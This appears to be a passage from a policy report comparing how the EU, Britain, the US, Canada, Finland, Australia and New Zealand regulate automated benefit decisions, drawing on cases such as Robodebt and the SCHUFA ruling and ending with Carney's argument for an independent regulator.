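|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Written assessment of risks, but no accuracy test | Mostly left to national law | Data protection authority can ban the processing |
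| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Required, with pass marks set in advance | Trained staff who can override the system | Agency must suspend a dangerous system, and a regulator can order its withdrawal |
| UK data protection law | Written assessment of risks, but no accuracy test | On request, if no person was meaningfully involved | Data protection regulator can ban the processing |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Required for high-impact AI in federal agencies | Required, with a way to appeal | Agency must stop using AI that does not comply, unless it grants a waiver |
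| Canada's directive | Published impact assessment and tests for bias | A person makes the final decision at the two highest of four impact levels | No independent regulator |
| Finland's 2023 rules | Quality assurance required | A person decides objections | Data protection authority, under EU law |
| Australia | Agency policy only | Appeal to a tribunal | No regulator for automated decisions |
| New Zealand | Ministry's own standard | Ministry's own standard | No regulator for automated decisions |

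### Europe's privacy law and a credit score

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, as stopping a benefit does. The article covers any kind of software, even a program that only does simple division, so it would apply to a scheme in the EU that raised debts without an officer, as Robodebt did.

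A government can lift this ban by passing a law that authorises automated decisions, provided the law includes suitable safeguards. Article 22 guarantees three safeguards (human intervention, a chance to give one's views and a way to contest the decision) only for decisions based on a contract or consent. Benefit decisions are normally based on legislation, so national parliaments choose the safeguards for most claimants.

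Agencies can also avoid Article 22 by having an official approve the computer's result. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, the woman could not have found out how her score was calculated, because the lender didn't know and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her.

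The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office. If a computer flags 1,000 claims and officials stop payment on 970 of them, a claimant could argue that the flag was the real decision. The court did not say how often people must follow a score before it counts as the decision. The argument would also be weaker if a flag led only to a request for a payslip, because that might not affect the claimant significantly enough for the law to apply.

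### The AI Act and software that isn't AI

The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk if they assess eligibility for essential public benefits or grant, reduce, stop or reclaim those benefits. *Recital 58* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) justifies this on the grounds that claimants depend on the benefits and are vulnerable in their dealings with the authorities.

The developer of a high-risk system must test it before launch against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and design it so that people can override and interrupt it. The agency must assign trained staff with the authority to do so, and public bodies must assess the effects on people's rights before they first use the system. If the agency has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or rights, it must suspend its use. For most benefits systems, however, the developer certifies its own compliance, and nobody from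 outside has to approve the launch.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in use by then are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but public authorities must make all their high-risk systems comply by 2 August 2030. An agency that starts using a risk score in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before it has to comply.

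The AI Act also probably leaves out most of the systems that have caused harm so far, because software counts as AI only if it infers how to produce its results. The law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) that the definition should not cover systems based on rules defined solely by people. The legal blog Privacy World's *Understanding the Scope of Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Definition* (2025) summarises official guidance that also excludes software which follows fixed instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling.

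Robodebt's averaging was a division followed by a benefit formula, so it would almost certainly fall outside the Act. The Universal Credit calculator and the automatic cancellations in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework probably would too. The boundary is less clear for a program that draws conclusions from a large body of law written as code, because the Act also counts as AI some methods that reason from knowledge people have written down. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) argues that the guidance repeats and enlarges this contradiction.

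The Act reaches further for learned models. The European Commission's draft examples in *Essential Services* classify a system that flags suspicious benefit applications as high-risk even if a case handler then investigates, because the flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay or suspension. By that reading, Amsterdam's Smart Check would have been high-risk. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* notes that the final version won't be binding either, because only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

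One of the draft exemptions covers a tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler, if the handler must also review the relevant information in the reports. This depends heavily on whether handlers actually do that review. If a busy handler reads only the summary, and it leaves out a sentence about seizures at night, the tool has in effect helped to decide the claim.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

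Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since loosened Article 22. Under the new rules, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026, a public body can generally make significant decisions by computer alone. It must tell people about these decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and arrange for a person to intervene if they ask.

All four safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone judging this to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance from the London local government technology office LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, says human review has to be timely, competent and more than a token gesture.

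This gives agencies an incentive to add an official's approval to a computer's decision, because they can then claim that the safeguards for automated decisions don't apply. HMRC, for example, said that its staff made every decision to suspend child benefit. If a court accepted a similar claim under the new test, the affected families would have to rely on other rights, such as appeals. An agency could prove its claim with evidence of what reviewers read, whom they called and how often they caught mistakes planted to test them.

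Ministers can also make regulations that specify which arrangements count as meaningful human involvement, if both Houses of Parliament approve. These regulations could either accept or rule out approvals that take only a few seconds.

A stricter rule applies to sensitive data such as health records. A computer alone can use these to make a significant decision only if the person explicitly consents, or if the law allows it and there is a substantial public interest. Anna Dent, in her newsletter Digital Welfare State, criticised the bill in 2025 for linking human oversight to the type of data instead of the harm a wrong decision could do. She has a point, because the stricter rule could cover a £5 change to a disability payment but not a Universal Credit award that falls to zero because of a wage record. Someone whose award falls to zero this way can still ask for a person to intervene, but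 the Act doesn't require the department to keep paying them while they wait.

Older laws may protect claimants better. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, explains that the Social Security Act 1998 allows computers to make benefit decisions but presumes a person is responsible for how the computers operate. A fully automated process with little oversight might not meet that condition. Claimants are also entitled to written reasons for decisions they can appeal, and public bodies must consider the effects on equality when they design a system.

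To use these rights, people have to know that a system exists. Counsel reports that by September 2025 campaigners had identified nine automated tools in welfare administration, and the public could learn very little about six of them. In March 2025, a minister said the department's automations had handled 44.46 million claims and saved 3.4 million staff hours. The average saving was less than five minutes per claim, so many of the automations probably handled small clerical steps, but the totals don't show which ones affected what people were paid.

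### Federal rules in North America

The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It gave federal agencies a year to introduce minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, which includes AI that is a main basis for decisions about access to benefits. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who run it and give people a way to appeal. They must stop using a system that does not comply, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive some of the requirements.

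These requirements are good, and they cover testing, review and stopping. But they bind only federal agencies, while states run Medicaid, SNAP and unemployment insurance, so the memorandum would not have covered Arkansas's care algorithm or Michigan's fraud system. Even if it had applied to states, it might not have covered these systems, because its definition of AI excludes software that follows only human-written rules.

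State claimants have an older protection under the US Constitution. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments. This is stronger than the British right to ask for a person to review a decision, because the hearing comes before the money stops.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, covers rule-based systems as well as learned models. Before launch, a federal department must complete and publish an impact assessment, which places the system at one of four levels according to how serious, lasting and reversible its effects could be. It must also test the system's data for unintended bias. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. Like the American memorandum, the directive applies only to the federal government, but provinces pay most basic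 social assistance.

### Finland's rules for rules

Finland has regulated systems that only apply human-written rules, which the AI Act leaves out. Since May 2023, its public authorities have been able to automate a decision only if the case needs no individual judgement or an official has already made that judgement. The system must follow rules that people have written in accordance with the law, so a machine-learning model cannot make the decision. If someone objects, a person must decide the objection.

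An authority must also document its rules, carry out quality assurance before automated decisions begin, and continue to monitor them. It must formally decide to start using the process. This gives auditors a dated document to compare with the law, and makes it harder for officials to say nobody knew who was responsible.

Finland's rules, properly applied, would have caught the problem in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework. They don't let a computer alone make decisions that need individual judgement, and cancelling a benefit became such a decision once Australian law said that an official "may" cancel it. The rules would have done less for Danielle Johnson, the dinner lady on Universal Credit, because the computer in her case applied the regulations correctly.

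### What Australia did with the royal commission's advice

In July 2023, the Robodebt royal commission recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automated government services (recommendation 17.1). It said that people should have a clear way to seek review, that departmental websites should explain in plain language how the automation works, and that "business rules and algorithms should be made available, to enable independent expert scrutiny". It also proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions (recommendation 17.2).

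More than three years later, neither the framework nor the body exists. According to Carney, the Attorney-General's Department opened a consultation in November 2024 and received over 40 formal submissions, but its consultation paper did not cover who would monitor or enforce the rules. In July 2026 the government promised to develop a framework for federal agencies, but Carney thinks it has given too little detail to justify much optimism. Australia also set up an AI Safety Institute in 2026, whose enforcement powers are unclear.

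In its transparency statement, Services Australia commits to trying out automation in controlled environments, pausing any system that stops meeting its requirements, and having a person check results "where appropriate". An agency that kept these promises would do well on all three points in the table, but Services Australia wrote them itself and decides whether it has kept them. Parliament did require a Digital Protections Framework for job seekers by law, but more than three years later it had still not been made. In December 2025, the employment department promised that public servants would once again take part in every penalty decision.

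New provisions on disability insurance require more disclosure. In 2026 Parliament added sections 59A to 59D to the law on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. These sections allow computers to take specific administrative actions. If a computer program makes a decision, the notice must state this. People keep their existing rights of review.

From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will require organisations, including federal agencies, to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computers make or substantially help to make, and the kinds of personal information involved. The requirement covers rule-based software, but the information goes in a general policy rather than a letter to the person affected.

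Neither duty would do much for someone given a false debt because their income was averaged. They could learn that a computer had made the decision, but not that it had spread six months' pay over a full year. According to Carney, even the experienced barrister in the two Federal Court cases against Robodebt did not know how it worked in detail.

People may also be unable to challenge a secret score. Australia uses a statistical tool, the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, to decide how much help an unemployed person receives, and therefore which tasks they must do to keep their benefit. People cannot appeal to a tribunal about the score because it does not count as a final decision. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a European in the same position could argue that the score does count as one. The Australian government announced in May 2026 that it would replace the tool.

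### New Zealand's one-day law

New Zealand's Parliament introduced and passed its new law on automated benefit decisions in one day, 28 May 2026. By using urgency, a procedure for passing bills quickly, the government skipped the committee stage, where the public can comment. According to CCS Disability Action, the Human Rights Commission warned that this removed an important chance to test the safeguards.

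The main safeguards are in the Ministry of Social Development's own standard, which the ministry can change without asking Parliament. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing automated decisions across government. CCS Disability Action wants the ministry to leave disability payments out of automation until the review is finished and its safeguards are law. That request is reasonable for decisions that need judgement about someone's health, but harder to justify for automatic renewals that only help the claimant.

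### Which duties has anyone enforced?

Courts have mostly used old laws, which also apply to human officials, to stop harmful systems. Australian judges ended income averaging because it could not prove a debt, and Arkansas lost because it had not properly consulted the public about its algorithm. In February 2020, a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to look for welfare fraud, because the law authorizing it violated the right to private life.

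Data protection law has also had some effect. The Dutch regulator fined the country's tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for how it used nationality data in the childcare benefits scandal, and another €3.7 million in 2022 over a fraud blacklist. These fines came years after the harm and moved money from one part of the state to another. An order to stop processing the data would protect claimants better. Both the GDPR and the AI Act let each EU country decide whether and how much regulators may fine public bodies.

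The duties written specifically for automated decisions have a much shorter record. The AI Act's rules for benefits systems and Australia's disclosure duty have not yet taken effect, and Britain's courts have had only eight months to interpret "meaningful human involvement". Canada's directive, the American memorandum and New Zealand's standard are in force, but they rely largely on governments to check their own compliance. New Zealand's ministry, for example, left most of its automated processes off its website, although its own standard requires it to publish them.

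### Carney's case for a regulator

Carney argues that reforms like these will not prevent another Robodebt, because the government controls both the launch and the budget that depends on it. Australian departments have to find savings, but the department that pays benefits cannot change the policy. According to research he cites, its two main ways to save money are therefore cheaper service and stricter compliance. Ministers also keep large savings measures secret until they announce the budget, so the government has already counted the savings before anyone consults claimants.

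He therefore expects little from consultation. He thinks governments usually choose a plan before asking claimants to approve it, and that for consultation to work, claimants would need a say in whether to automate at all. Piloting is weak for the same reason, unless the finance department accepts from the start that the results may reduce the savings.

The failures described earlier largely support Carney. Robodebt's pilots began after a Cabinet committee had approved the scheme, and HMRC removed a safeguard after its pilot. But Amsterdam cancelled Smart Check after its pilot, even though this meant losing the forecast savings. Pilots can work if the people in charge are willing to lose the savings, and Carney is right that a law on testing cannot make them willing.

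Carney's second argument is against laws that match the strength of safeguards to the level of risk. Suppose a fault underpays a million people by $3 a fortnight. Each person loses $78 a year, and an official assessing a single decision would probably call the risk low. Together they lose $78 million a year. Carney's real example is Australia's unlawful income apportionment. He adds that a small debt can feel much worse to someone with very little money, especially if it comes with an accusation.

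He overstates when he says that apportionment did exactly as much harm as Robodebt. Apportionment probably affected more debts, but it typically changed them by less than $100, while Robodebt's false debts averaged about A$2,200.

Risk levels can also take scale into account. The AI Act classes AI that assesses benefit eligibility as high-risk whatever the amount of money, with exemptions for minor tasks. When choosing between its four levels, Canada could also consider how many people are affected and how long a fault is likely to go unnoticed. Carney's objection is strongest against systems that judge each decision separately.

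He concludes that Australia needs an independent regulator with enforcement powers. He favours a proposal by the legal scholars Benedict Sheehy and Yee-Fui Ng for a body that would review individual cases and continually monitor whether systems work as intended. He also wants claimants and experts to have full access to the code. If a company refuses to sell software on those terms, he thinks the government should build its own, even if it costs more.

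### Cost, delay and the watchdogs that already exist

A regulator with 100 staff at $200,000 each, including overheads, would cost $20 million a year. Carney puts the full cost of the 2025 Robodebt settlement at A$548.5 million, so the regulator would pay for itself if it prevented one settlement of that size every 27 years. This estimate leaves out the extra work for agencies, but also the harm that compensation doesn't cover.

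Delay is a better objection. Carney himself says that public hearings before an independent body, like those for planning permission, would probably give adequate protection before launch, but that cost, delay and politics have kept them from being a serious option. A year of hearings about New Zealand's automatic heating supplement, for example, could have left many people waiting through the winter. The regulator could let agencies launch automatic grants after giving notice and require approval only for automated adverse decisions, where delay postpones savings but doesn't take away anyone's income.

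Australia's government has given more weight to the costs of regulation. In August 2025 its Productivity Commission recommended pausing plans for mandatory rules on high-risk AI, and the government has since dropped the idea of a separate AI law. Light rules are easier to justify for businesses than for a benefits agency, because customers can often go elsewhere but claimants can't.

Opponents can also say that Australia already has enough watchdogs. The Administrative Review Tribunal, created since Robodebt, can refer widespread problems to department heads and an advisory council, and it publishes its reasons in important cases. Carney welcomes these changes but calls them untested. They also depend on someone bringing a case, which very few people with Robodebts did.

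Existing accountability can be quick when many people lose money at once and know it, as they did when HMRC stopped their child benefit. It was much slower for faults that claimants could not see, such as apportionment and the unlawful cancellations in the Targeted Compliance Framework. A regulator that sampled decisions itself would help most with such faults.

It would have the same weakness as other watchdogs if it relied on what departments told it, as the Ombudsman did when an official misled him about Robodebt. The government would also appoint its head and set its budget. Parliament could reduce these problems by funding it for a fixed term and giving it the right to examine systems for itself. The EU has just given its AI Office the power to inspect premises, demand access to the systems it supervises and an explanation of them, and order operators to keep the evidence.

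An Australian regulator would also need the power to suspend adverse decisions while it investigates. As of October 2026, someone with a false debt can appeal, complain to the Ombudsman or go to court, but no regulator is responsible for stopping the automated system from repeating the error in other people's cases.
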